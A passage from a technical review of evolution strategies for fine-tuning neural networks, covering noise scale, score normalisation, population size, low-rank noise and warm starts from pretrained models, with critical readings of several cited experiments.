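| Share of stored weights that differ between a copy and the current model | Well below 100% | Rounding erases the noise | Raise σ, use stochastic rounding, or run the copies in higher precision |
| Share of stored weights that change after an update | Small, although the copies differ | Rounding erases the update | Keep a 32-bit master copy, or carry the remainder forward |
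| Number of distinct scores among the copies | Most copies tie, although their weights differ | The score is too coarse for this σ | Raise σ, add questions or use a graded score |
| Spread of the copies' scores, compared with the scoring noise s | Less than about 1.4 times s | The signal is lost in scoring noise | Use the same questions and seeds for all copies, add questions or raise σ |
| Drift and current score | Drift keeps growing, score is flat or falling | z-scores turn noise into full-length random steps | Fix the scoring first; with very few copies, try raw scores or a floor on the standard deviation |
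| Progress after restarting from the stalled checkpoint | More copies don't help, a larger σ does | Local optimum | Train with the larger σ, then reduce it |
| Share of copies that beat the parent, in classical ES | Nearly half, with slow, steady progress | σ is below the evolution window | Let the strategy adapt σ |
| Copies' scores and current score | Nearly all copies are worse, but the current model improves | Normal for a well-chosen σ | Nothing |
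| Copies' scores and current score | All copies score about the same, far below the current model | σ is too large | Lower σ |
| Scores on training questions and on new questions | Only the training score rises | Overfitting to the training questions | Use more questions or change them between updates |

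## Setting the population and the step length

After choosing σ, the user of ES still has to decide how to turn the scores into coefficients for the noise vectors, how many copies N to score, and how far to move. These choices interact, because changing the score normalisation changes the step length even if the learning rate α stays the same, and the best α grows with N.

### From scores to coefficients

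Every version of the update has the form

step = (α/N) Σ c_i ε_i,

where c_i is the coefficient that copy i gets for its score. In each weight, the sum adds N nearly independent Gaussian numbers with variances c_i². The step therefore has a length of about

α c_rms √(d/N),

where c_rms is the root mean square of the coefficients.

| Coefficient | c_rms | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | About the mean score, if the copies differ little | Long steps, mostly random |
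| Raw score minus the mean | Spread of the scores | Steps shrink when the copies score alike |
| Rank, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.30 for 30 copies | Fixed length, ignores the size of the gaps |
| z-score | 1 | Fixed length, keeps the relative size of the gaps |

Suppose the copies average 50% accuracy and typically differ from that by 4 percentage points. Not subtracting the mean from the scores makes the step about 12 times as long, and all the extra length is random. The unnormalised estimator that Ba and colleagues define does not subtract the mean, which is probably one reason why z-scores gave higher rewards in their runs.

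With ranks, α must be a little over three times as large as with z-scores to give the same step length. At that length, if the scores follow a bell curve, ranks move the weights about 98% as far uphill as z-scores do. Ranks are safer when σ is large enough to break an occasional copy. If one of 30 copies scores zero and the rest behave as in the example above, its z-score is −4.9 and it accounts for 81% of the squared length of the step, compared with 9% when ranks are used. Tied copies should get the same rank, because ordering them arbitrarily adds noise.

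### One score per direction or two

Antithetic pairs halve the number of directions that N copies explore. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the subtraction cancels. As in the previous section, let g be the slope of the score, Q its curvature and s the scoring noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the scoring errors of the two copies in a pair. For N copies in total, the squared error of the gradient estimate in each weight is about

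independent noise: (‖g‖² + s²/σ² + ½σ²tr(Q²)) / N

antithetic pairs: (2‖g‖² + (1 − ρ)s²/σ²) / N.

Pairs remove the curvature term and a share ρ of the scoring noise, but they double the error from exploring too few directions. In the previous section's invented example, all three terms for independent noise equal 100 at the best σ. The two designs then have the same total error if ρ is zero, and pairs have slightly less if ρ is positive.

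Ba and colleagues compared the designs on GSM8K for three epochs, with the same number of scored copies and the same normalisation. Pairing improved neither the training reward nor the score on new questions. To find out why, they measured how closely the scores of the two copies in a pair agreed at σ = 0.001 under different kinds of scoring.

| Scoring | Correlation within a pair | Variance of the difference, relative to one score |
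|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, each copy writes new answers, same random seed | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| GSM8K, each copy writes new answers, different seeds | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of sentences), loss on a fixed batch | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K, the original model writes the answers once and each copy computes their probability | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Noise in the weights can change an early word of an answer, and the rest of the answer then changes too, even with the same seed. Pairing works well when the copies only rescore fixed text, as in most earlier work on zeroth-order fine-tuning.

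The last column is too harsh a test because subtraction also doubles the part of the score that comes from the slope, so a difference with twice the variance can still be informative. The training run is better evidence, and its result matches the near-tie in the formula. For reasoning tasks with newly written answers, independent noise with z-scores is the simpler choice.

### The step compared with the perturbation radius

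With z-scores, c_rms is 1 and the step has length α√(d/N). The copies lie at a distance of about σ√d from the current weights. Dividing one by the other removes d:

step length / perturbation radius = (α/σ) / √N.

For σ = 0.0015, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the ratio of the step length to the copies' distance from the current weights is 0.5/5.48 ≈ 0.09. In a model with seven billion weights, the copies are about 125 units away and the step is about 11 units long. The Sudoku runs of Dailey and colleagues had the same ratio. Ba and colleagues used σ = 0.0015, α = 0.00025 and N = 32, which gives a ratio of 0.03.

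As in the previous section, curvature worsens the objective by ½σ²tr(Q) for an average copy and by α²tr(Q)/(2N) for the random part of the step. The second amount is the first multiplied by the square of the ratio α/(σ√N). It is 0.8% of the first when the ratio is 0.09, and the two are equal when the ratio is 1.

Averaging does not shrink the useful part of the step. The update moves αu along the gradient, where the share u measures how reliably the scores indicate the slope. A copy typically moves σ in that direction. If αu is several times σ, the update moves further uphill than nearly any copy did, and the slope may not continue that far.

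A ratio far above 1 therefore breaks the model, usually within a few updates. Updates can also stop improving the model at a ratio well below 1. In the invented example, the expected gain is largest at a ratio of 0.32 and reaches zero at 0.63. At a ratio of 1, each update loses about 1.8 percentage points.

A ratio far below 1 is safe but slow. If α is cut to a tenth, moving the same distance uphill takes ten times as many updates, and so ten times as many scored copies, but the loss from random movement over that distance also falls to a tenth. At very small α, rounding can also erase the updates.

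The ratio suggests another explanation for the two-pair experiment in the previous section, where z-scored runs collapsed and raw-score runs did not. Both used σ = 0.001 and α = 0.001. If α already includes the 1/σ factor, the z-scored runs had a ratio of 0.7. (With a separate 1/σ, every weight would have moved by about 0.7 per update, which would ruin any language model.) For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the measured accuracy and correlation imply that paired scores typically differed by 0.13, so the raw-score runs had a ratio of about 0.1. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* attributes the collapse to losing information about the size of the differences, but the z-scored steps were also about seven times as long. A z-scored run with a seventh of the learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations.

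### Why about 30 copies can tune billions of weights

Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 perturbed copies of the network per update, and Zhang and colleagues used 10,000, for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models a thousand times larger. At that size, the cosine between a 30-copy update and the true gradient is below 0.0001, so nearly all of the movement is random.

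The expected change in the score per update, αu‖g‖ − α²tr(Q)/(2N), explains why this can still work. The number of weights d does not appear in it. The update raises the score on average if

N > α tr(Q) / (2u‖g‖).

In the invented example, this requires five copies. Adding a billion weights that hardly affect the score changes neither the slope nor the total curvature, so five copies are still enough. The random movement becomes much longer, but the extra movement is in directions that hardly affect the score. N has to grow with d only if the new weights add to the total curvature.

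Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that language models near their pretrained weights are in this situation. They suppose that a small number k of stiff directions, in which the score curves strongly, decides whether a perturbation helps. The part of a Gaussian noise vector that lies in those k directions has the same distribution however many other weights there are, so under this assumption the chance that a random copy improves the score depends on k and not on d. Many different noise vectors are equally good because they agree in those k directions.

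The idea predates its use for ES. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that gradient training in a low-dimensional subspace could tune common language models as well as training all the weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes the same combination of a broad basin left by pretraining and a few task-relevant directions within it. It also cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. Random weights have no such basin, and Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining does need large populations.

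Liang and colleagues tested the prediction by perturbing four Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The tasks were GSM8K, multiple-choice science questions and a commonsense test. For each model, task and σ, they scored batches of 240 perturbed copies on the same 320 questions and calculated how much the best of N copies improved on the original model. At σ = 0.0003, the gain flattened at N ≈ 30–40 for every model size. On GSM8K, the share of copies that beat the original was 3%, 63%, 49% and 43%, from the smallest model to the largest. At σ = 0.003, no copy beat the original.

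This is weaker support than it looks. The expected best of N draws from any bell curve flattens in much the same way as N grows. It lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.0 for 30 and 2.2 for 50, so the flattening would appear with any number of stiff directions. The copies were also selected and judged on the same questions, so some of the winners probably won by luck. ES also averages the copies instead of keeping the best one. The result does show that useful copies don't become rarer as models grow, at least up to 7 billion weights.

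Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used perturbed scores on GSM8K to estimate the spectrum of the smoothed objective's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The effective number of directions that account for the curvature fell as the models grew, but they do not claim that larger models have fewer stiff directions.

### Why the reward can rise and then fall

The same geometry can make the reward fall during a long run. Liang and colleagues tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 GSM8K problems and found that the training reward rose and then declined with both ES and GRPO. On Countdown, ES runs with populations of 10, 20 and 30 copies showed the same pattern over 2,000 updates. Larger populations delayed the decline and made it smaller.

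Their explanation uses a quadratic score with 128 weights, 16 with curvature 1 and the rest with curvature 0.05. The high-curvature weights reach their best values quickly, which produces the early gains. Random movement in the other 112 weights builds up slowly, because their low curvature pulls them back only slowly. Each of these weights does little harm to the score, but their combined harm eventually outweighs the gains.

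Liang and colleagues suggest stopping early, enlarging the population, shrinking the steps or lowering σ as the run goes on. They assume that the random movement per update is proportional to σ/√N. But if the update uses z-scores, this movement is α/√N in each weight regardless of σ, so lowering α or raising N would reduce it but lowering σ alone would not.

### Population sizes in practice

Ba and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 8 to 64 copies per update. The table gives the smoothed training reward.

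| Model | Update | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 100 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.509 |
| | 300 | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 100 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.824 |
| | 300 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion weights | 100 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| | 300 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

They conclude that larger models need smaller populations, because the reward with 16 copies came within 0.01 of the reward with 64 copies for the two larger models but not for the smallest. However, the larger models had less room to improve. As a share of the reward still missing with 64 copies, the gap between 16 and 64 copies was 7.5% for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. With 8 copies, the gaps were 18%, 10% and 13%. The smallest model clearly needs more copies than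 the others, but the table shows no further drop in the number needed from 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

Going from 32 to 64 copies doubles the computation and gains almost nothing here, though it might gain more with a larger α. With z-scores, the best α in the quadratic model is Nu‖g‖/tr(Q), which is proportional to N. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives a related result for raw scores that vary smoothly, such as log-probabilities. If α grows in proportion to N, the total uphill movement and the total random movement depend only on the total number of copies scored in the run. Twenty updates with 30 copies and 600 updates with one copy are then equivalent, as long as the slope changes little along the way. A user with many idle processors can therefore finish sooner by choosing a large N and a large α, as long as α does not approach σ.

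For right-or-wrong scores, ties set a lower limit on N. If a pair ties with probability q, all N pairs tie with probability qᴺ, and the update then contains no information. The paper's rule is to choose at least

N_avail = ⌈ln δ / ln q⌉

pairs, where δ is the acceptable share of empty updates and the brackets mean rounding up. A user can measure q with the previous section's test, which scores 200 pairs on one batch and counts the ties. With 16 questions per batch, this takes 6,400 answers. For the three models in that test and δ = 0.05, two pairs were enough for every model with 16 or 32 questions, and three with 8 questions. The largest model needed five pairs with 4 questions.

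The rule gives only a minimum population, because it guarantees that some pair differs but not that the difference reflects the slope. For z-scored fine-tuning with right-or-wrong scores, about 30 copies is still a sensible default, with 64 for a small or weak model.

### Low-rank noise

With dense noise, a program usually loads one copy, generates hundreds of answers to keep the GPU busy, and then loads the next. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with the low-rank noise from an earlier section, which lets all the copies share the multiplication by the unperturbed weights. They call the method EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning). For a weight matrix W of size m × n:

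1. For each copy i, draw two thin Gaussian matrices from a random seed, A_i of size m × r and B_i of size n × r. The copy's noise is E_i = A_i B_iᵀ/√r, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Put all the copies in one batch. If x_i is the input of copy i to this layer, the output is Wx_i + (σ/√r) A_i(B_iᵀx_i).
3. Score the copies, normalise the scores to c_i, and rebuild the noise from the seeds.
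4. Update W ← W + (α/N) Σ c_i E_i.

Every answer in the batch can come from a different copy. The update can have a rank of up to Nr, because it sums N different matrices of rank r. With 32 copies and r = 1, the total change can reach full rank after 128 updates.

The estimate has two possible weaknesses. Each copy explores only a restricted set of directions, which might make the average noisier. The gradient formula in the first section also assumes Gaussian noise, and a product of Gaussian matrices is not Gaussian. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the difference between this update and that of ordinary ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r, and that it vanishes even for r = 1 as the number of weights grows without limit.

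Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out what happens at the ranks and noise scales that people use. The extra noise turned out to be small. When the score changes in a straight line, the squared error of the estimate is proportional to

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r,

and dense Gaussian noise gives mn + 1. At r = 1 the increase is 0.098% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. For a 16 × 16 block it is 26%, and their measurement on blocks of a small language model also gave 26%.

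Low-rank noise can, in principle, make the average update point in the wrong direction. The score can be written as a sum of waves across the space of weights. Rank-r noise multiplies the gradient of a wave with spatial frequency f by an extra factor of 1/(1 + σ²f²/r). Because this factor depends on frequency, the average update can turn away from the gradient of the smoothed objective. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score for a 2 × 2 matrix, with σ = 1, in which rank-one updates move away from a strict local optimum and rank-two updates move towards it. The earlier guarantees do not cover this case because they describe only the limits of high rank and many weights.

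In practice the effect seems negligible, and it disappears if the score is quadratic. At σ = 0.001 and r = 1, the extra shrinkage is only 1% even for a part of the score that completes a full wave over a distance of 0.06. In two blocks of the language model, the average update had a cosine of 0.980 to 0.984 with the backpropagated gradient, with little difference between ranks 1 and 8. In training runs, rank 8 took 12–25% longer per update and did not reliably increase the reward, while raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the reward by 70–100%. Rank 1 is therefore the natural default, and tuning σ is more useful than tuning the rank.

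Kaya and Hashemi also replaced the antithetic pairs used in the released EGGROLL code. Their version, LOO-ROLL, scores each noise matrix once and subtracts the average score of all the other copies. This is the same as subtracting the average of all N copies and multiplying the difference by N/(N − 1). Their program then standardises the scores, which cancels this factor, so LOO-ROLL amounts to the z-scored loop from the first section with low-rank noise.

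With the same number of scored copies, this halved the squared error of the gradient estimate, as the formula for independent noise predicts when slope is the main source of error. The better estimate alone hardly helped training, and 13 of 14 comparisons with equal numbers of copies showed no clear difference in the final result. The gains came from scoring half as many copies per update and using the time saved for more updates. On a model with 14 billion weights, LOO-ROLL made about 523 updates in 29 hours and antithetic EGGROLL made 200. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 52.8% for LOO-ROLL and 44.7% for EGGROLL. With equal time, 11 of the 14 settings improved significantly in individual tests and none got significantly worse.

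Both methods used the same α in these runs, so LOO-ROLL could also cover more distance in the same time. A larger α might have closed part of the gap for the antithetic runs, but Kaya and Hashemi did not test one.

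## Starting evolution strategies from trained weights

ES can use large noise and long steps when it starts from random weights, because there is little performance to lose. When it starts from trained weights, useful variants may be close by, but a few badly sized updates can erase what the earlier training achieved. ES has improved pretrained language models and robot controllers, but it has also ruined the performance of a simulated walker and a small routing network. The size of the noise and steps seems to explain much of the difference.

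### Random copies of a pretrained language model

Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often noise alone improves a pretrained model. They define the solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the accuracy on a task. They used σ = 0.001 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and scored 500 copies of each. With m = 0, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The shares for larger margins also rose.

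A share near 60% could occur even if the noise added to the weights had no effect. The models sampled their answers at random, so every score includes some luck, and without any effect from the noise about half of the copies would match or beat the original. If the original's own score also came out a third of a standard deviation too low, the share would be 64%. The trend therefore shows mainly that noise of this size damages small models but not large ones.

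The same paper reports that the copies are specialists. Across seven tasks in maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, a copy that improved on one task often got worse on another. This specialization, measured as one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, rose with model size. Luck in scoring inflates this measure too, because luck on one task is independent of luck on another, and luck matters most in the models that noise changes least.

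A smaller experiment shows more directly what earlier training contributes. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue one-dimensional curves, made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, and looked for copies that continued a straight line well. The outcome depended on the pretraining:

- Without pretraining, small noise hardly changed the predictions, and good solutions were far away.
- After pretraining on a mixture of curves, the copies produced many different continuations, and the best ones followed the line more closely than the original network did.
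- After pretraining on straight lines only, the network was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it.

A language model that has seen many kinds of text resembles the network trained on the mixture.

### Guessing and voting

If good copies are common, a search may not need updates at all. Gan and Isola tested this with a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, with noise of scale 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
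2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. For each test question, collect one answer from each of the 50 copies and return the most common one.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for two of their models. All the training methods used the same amount of training computation.

| Method | Answers per question | Countdown, 0.5 billion weights | GSM8K, 0.5 billion | Countdown, 3 billion | GSM8K, 3 billion |
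|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.1 | 39.9 | 10.0 | 79.8 |
| Original model, majority vote | 50 | 0.3 | 41.0 | 12.8 | 82.5 |
| GRPO | 1 | 13.0 | 48.4 | 32.6 | 83.2 |
| ES | 1 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 85.8 |
| RandOpt | 50 | 8.4 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 87.1 |
| ES, majority vote | 50 | 11.2 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

It is fair to compare RandOpt with a majority vote over 50 answers from the original model, since RandOpt also votes over 50 answers. On Countdown, with a model of 3 billion weights, RandOpt scored 58.4% and the original model's vote scored 12.8%. These questions were not used to select the copies, so luck on the training questions cannot explain the gap, and some of the copies really were better than the original. The single best copy also beat the original model, but by much less than the vote of 50 copies did.

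ES with a vote did better than RandOpt in all four columns. Without a vote, ES improved the smallest model on GSM8K even though almost none of that model's copies matched the original at σ = 0.001. Dailey and colleagues showed in their Sudoku runs that ES does not need copies that are better than their parent. RandOpt also improved the smallest model on GSM8K, probably because different copies make different mistakes and a vote cancels some of them.

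Part of the gain on GSM8K came from formatting. With a strict answer checker, RandOpt brought the 3-billion-weight model to 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered wrong. A large share of GRPO's gains also came from correcting the format. A warm start can therefore score very well on a benchmark because a small change to the weights was enough to fix the answer format.

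Gan and Isola also applied RandOpt to untrained models, and accuracy stayed near zero at every size. With pretrained models, RandOpt needs 50 answers per question at test time. To avoid this, they trained a single model by gradient descent on answers from the 50 copies. With 3 billion weights, it reached 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for voting among the copies.

### Refining a robot controller after PPO

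A robot controller that already succeeds in most attempts is another good candidate for a warm start. Policy-gradient estimates become small and noisy near a good policy, so progress slows. In *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with PPO for 67–83% of a fixed simulation budget and with ES for the rest. They compared this with using PPO for the whole budget.

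The experiments used ES with Gaussian noise and with triangular noise. Triangular noise on each weight is most likely to be near zero and never exceeds σ. The table gives success rates over nine random seeds, with standard deviations for the individual tasks.

| Task | PPO only | PPO, then Gaussian ES | PPO, then triangular ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 75.2% ± 18.8 | 76.0% ± 19.6 | 80.6% ± 15.2 |
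| Open a drawer | 67.0% ± 31.4 | 75.8% ± 33.2 | 97.8% ± 1.9 |
| Insert a peg into a tight hole | 53.8% ± 19.4 | 57.8% ± 15.1 | 72.3% ± 5.7 |
| All tasks, average of the middle half of runs | 67.2% | 73.7% | 85.0% |

Triangular ES clearly helped on the drawer and peg tasks and made the results much more consistent. The evidence for Gaussian ES is weak. A randomly chosen run with it had a 55.6% chance of beating a run with PPO alone (confidence interval 39.6% to 70.7%), so it may not have helped.

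Hirschowitz and Ramos attribute the benefit of triangular noise to its hard limit. However, triangular noise with half-width σ has a variance of σ²/6, so its standard deviation is only 41% of that of Gaussian noise with the same σ. They report that triangular noise reduced the variance of the gradient estimate by 83.1%. The smaller noise variance would by itself reduce it by 83.3%, because the update multiplies the noise vectors by standardised ranks, whose size does not depend on the noise. The triangular runs therefore had smaller perturbations and steps about 41% as long.

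The shape of the noise should matter little in a network with thousands of weights. Along any direction that mixes many weights, triangular noise adds up to something close to Gaussian, and with either shape nearly all the copies lie at about the same distance from the centre. Hirschowitz and Ramos tuned the settings for the triangular version and reused them for the Gaussian one. A Gaussian run with σ and the step length both reduced to 41% would show whether the triangular noise's limit contributes anything. Until someone runs it, the simplest explanation is that ES starting from a good controller needs smaller noise and steps than these Gaussian settings gave.

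### A warm start that did not pay off

Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, hoped that pretraining would make a large network easier for ES to train. They used a Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent observations, actions and a target return. It had 825,098 weights, and its task was Humanoid, the simulated walking robot. They first trained a small network with SAC, another gradient-based reinforcement learning method, then used gradient descent to train the transformer to copy its actions. Both networks scored about 4,000 when ES training began.

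With the σ and α that worked from random weights, ES randomised the transformer in the first updates, so Lorenc and Neruda cut both values to 0.01. The score still fell for the first few updates before it recovered. The warm-started runs then improved much earlier than runs from random weights, but their later progress was slower. ES reached a median return of about 8,400 without pretraining, and Lorenc and Neruda concluded that pretraining was not really necessary.

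The warm start did have one advantage, in that most runs still improved with half the population, while ES from random weights usually failed. The final gaits of the warm-started runs also resembled those of the pretrained network, so ES preserved some of the pretrained behavior.

Lorenc and Neruda suggest that gradient training produces brittle weights because it looks for a point with a low loss, whether or not neighbouring points also have one. ES needs the neighbouring points to work too, so it must make the network robust before it can improve its performance. This fits the finding of Lehman and colleagues that ES-trained networks tolerate noise better than networks trained by other methods.

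Their settings allow two other explanations. First, the steps may have been too long for the new noise. The update divides by σ, so cutting σ and α by the same factor moves the copies closer to the centre without shortening the steps. A run that lowered only α would test this. Second, the warm-started runs did not use virtual batch normalisation, a rescaling of the network's inputs that makes ES more reliable, because the pretrained transformer had not learned with it.

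*Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Lorenc, 2025), a follow-up, repeated the test with forms of ES that reward new behaviour. These methods store earlier behaviours in an archive and give higher scores to copies that behave differently from these. The pretrained transformer made no progress when novelty was the only objective. ES sometimes improved it when the score averaged novelty and return, but starting from random weights worked better.

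Lorenc's main explanation is that the archive started empty. The pretrained network could already walk, but simple behaviours still counted as new, so the search rewarded the network for rediscovering them. He proposes training a small network with novelty-based ES first, then passing both its archive and its behaviour to the larger network. For the brittle weights, he suggests starting with a low σ and α and raising both gradually. Neither idea has been tested yet.

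### A routing task that hides its gradient

Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, compared several starting points on an artificial task with a known solution. A small frozen language model has 16 adapters, sets of extra trainable weights that modify its output. For each token, a router scores the adapters and a top-k rule activates the four with the highest scores. The vocabulary has 128 tokens in four groups of 32, and within a group each token almost completely determines the next. The loss is cross-entropy, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). Uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 128 = 4.852 nats, while specialised adapters with perfect routing reach 0.042.

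ES used 16 antithetic pairs per update, coefficients based on ranks, and a learning rate α of 1. The experiment that favours ES, which Kumaresan labels G4, went as follows:

1. Train the adapters with SGD for 3,000 steps, with the router switched off and four adapters reserved for each token group.
2. Freeze the adapters and reset the router to random weights.
3. Train only the router for 1,500 updates, with SGD or with ES.

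Even a random router gave a loss of 0.0892, because specialised adapters account for most of the performance when routing is poor. Better routing could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.047 nats. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Method | σ | Loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | – | 0.0892 | 0.2% |
| ES, no noise (control) | 0 | 0.0893 | −0.1% |
| ES | 0.001 | 0.0811 | 17.4% |
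| ES | 0.01 | 0.0769 | 26.2% |
| ES | 0.1 | 0.0629 | 55.9% |
| ES | 1 | 0.0678 | 45.5% |

SGD made no progress because of the top-k rule. The gradient reaches only the four adapters that the router selected, so it contains no information about whether an unselected adapter would have done better. ES adds noise to the router's weights, which changes the selection, and can then compare the scores of different selections. This is the hard-choice problem from the section on which problems suit ES, and ES solved over half of it here.

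The result applies to plain SGD, which Kumaresan tried with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.01. Engineers who train routers with gradients often add a loss term that spreads the tokens over the adapters, but he did not test such a term or a softer selection rule. ES also started from adapters that already contained the solution, so it only had to find which ones to use.

### The same method without the prepared adapters

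In the other experiments, G5 to G8, the adapters had no such preparation. The router and adapters trained together, about 557,000 weights in all.

From random weights (G5), neither method learned much in 1,500 updates. Over ten seeds, SGD ended at a loss of 4.898 nats, ES with σ = 0.001 at 4.835 and ES with σ = 0.1 at 4.864. ES's lead was statistically significant, but all three losses are close to the 4.852 nats of uniform guessing.

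For the warm start (G6), Kumaresan trained the network with SGD for 5,000 steps, which brought the loss to 4.549, and then continued for 1,500 updates with either method. In G7 he repeated this with lower noise, to test whether the noise had been too large, and with five seeds instead of three. The table shows the change in loss from the warm start, so positive numbers mean the loss increased.

| Method | σ | G6 | G7 |
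|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | – | −0.180 | −0.177 |
| ES, no noise (control) | 0 | −0.009 | – |
| ES | 0.00001 | – | +0.467 |
| ES | 0.0001 | – | +0.458 |
| ES | 0.0005 | – | +0.356 |
| ES | 0.001 | +0.265 | +0.238 |
| ES | 0.01 | +0.456 | – |
| ES | 0.1 | +0.288 | – |
| ES | 1 | +0.417 | – |

Every run with noise made the network worse. In G7, the damage grew as σ shrank. Kumaresan had expected that if a poor choice of σ were the problem, the damage would follow a U-shaped curve, with some noise level that preserved the warm start. He took the steady trend as evidence against that explanation.

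G8 reversed the order, running ES with σ = 0.001 for 5,000 updates from random weights and then SGD for 1,500 steps. The average final loss over five seeds was 4.693 nats, compared with 4.386 for 6,500 steps of SGD alone and 4.696 for 6,500 updates of ES alone. The SGD phase lowered the loss by only 0.020, which is not statistically significant, but SGD from random weights had also made no progress in 1,500 steps in G5. ES did not give SGD a head start, and replacing most of a run's SGD steps with ES raised the final loss.

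ES and SGD had the same number of updates, but ES used roughly ten times as much computation. Each ES update scored 32 copies, while an SGD step takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

The warm start was weak and very different from a pretrained language model. Its loss of 4.549 was only about 6% of the way from uniform guessing to the best achievable loss, and even SGD alone got only a tenth of the way in G8.

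The appendix adds some doubt about the numbers. Its seed-by-seed results for G5 and G6 do not match the averages in the main text. For G6, the appendix describes ES on the router alone and reports changes of at most 0.001 nats for ES and about −0.013 for SGD. For G8 the averages agree, but the appendix lists three seeds instead of five. Their final losses lie within about 0.001 nats of each other, although the main text gives a standard deviation of 0.040. The seed-by-seed results for G7 do match, so the low-noise numbers are more reliable.

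### Why lower noise did more damage

Kumaresan gives two explanations for G7. In the main text, he argues that with small σ the rank-based update drives the weights out of the region that SGD found, without enough useful signal to reach another good one. In a table caption, he writes that with very low noise the loss stays at the level of random adapters.

The caption cannot be right, because the warm start was already well below that level. A run that fails to escape keeps its loss, but the loss in these runs rose. If the G7 runs also started near 4.55, the loss of those with σ = 0.00001 rose to about 5.0, roughly where networks with random weights begin. So G7 is not an example of the stalling described in the section on very low noise.

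The main-text explanation is closer, but the update rule allows a more specific one. As printed, the rule is

θ ← θ + (α/σ) (1/P) Σ u_i ε_i,

where P is the 16 pairs, u_i are the rank-based coefficients, and the noise ε_i already has standard deviation σ. Writing ε_i = σz_i, with z_i standard Gaussian noise, gives

θ ← θ + (α/P) Σ u_i z_i.

The σ cancels, so every run in the sweep took steps of the same length. For 16 pairs, the printed formula for the coefficients gives a vector u of length about 0.37. With α = 1 and d = 557,000, the step length is about

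α ‖u‖ √d / P = 0.37 × 746 / 16 ≈ 17.

If the code ranks all 32 copies together, the same calculation gives about 13, which doesn't affect the results below. Each weight moves by about 0.023 per update, slightly more than the 0.02 spread of the router's random starting weights in G4. After 1,500 updates, each weight has moved by about 0.9 if the steps point in unrelated directions.

The table compares this step with the perturbation radius σ√d.

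| σ | Perturbation radius | Step length / radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0075 | 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.075 | 230 |
| 0.0005 | 0.37 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 750 | 0.023 |

The language-model runs in the previous section had ratios of 0.03 to 0.09. At σ = 0.00001, Kumaresan's ES measured the loss within 0.0075 of the current weights, then moved the weights a distance of 17. Lowering σ brought the measurements closer to the current weights but did not shorten the step.

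This explanation also fits the way the damage leveled off at very small σ. It was +0.467 at σ = 0.00001 and +0.458 at σ = 0.0001, although different seeds at the same σ varied by up to 0.22. When σ is very small, the differences between the copies' losses shrink in proportion to σ, but ranks ignore the size of those differences, so the order of the copies and the update stop depending on σ. If rounding or scoring noise hides the differences instead, the order is random, but the steps are just as long, so the damage still levels off.

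The long steps also seem to have erased the benefit of starting from trained weights. With σ = 0.001, ES ended at 4.835 from random weights and 4.815 from SGD-trained ones. With σ = 0.1, it ended at 4.864 and 4.837. After 1,500 ES updates, the 5,000 steps of earlier training improved the result by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. Lorenc and Neruda saw much the same effect when their transformer trained as if from scratch.

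The same steps did no harm in G4, because the router there was random and the valuable adapters were frozen. The step is shorter than the radius only at σ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two settings that closed the gap the most.

Those larger values cause a different problem for the warm start. Noise of 0.1 per weight is five times the spread of the router's starting weights, so the copies probably retain little of what SGD had learned. The sweep therefore never combined small noise with small steps, and a warm start needs both.

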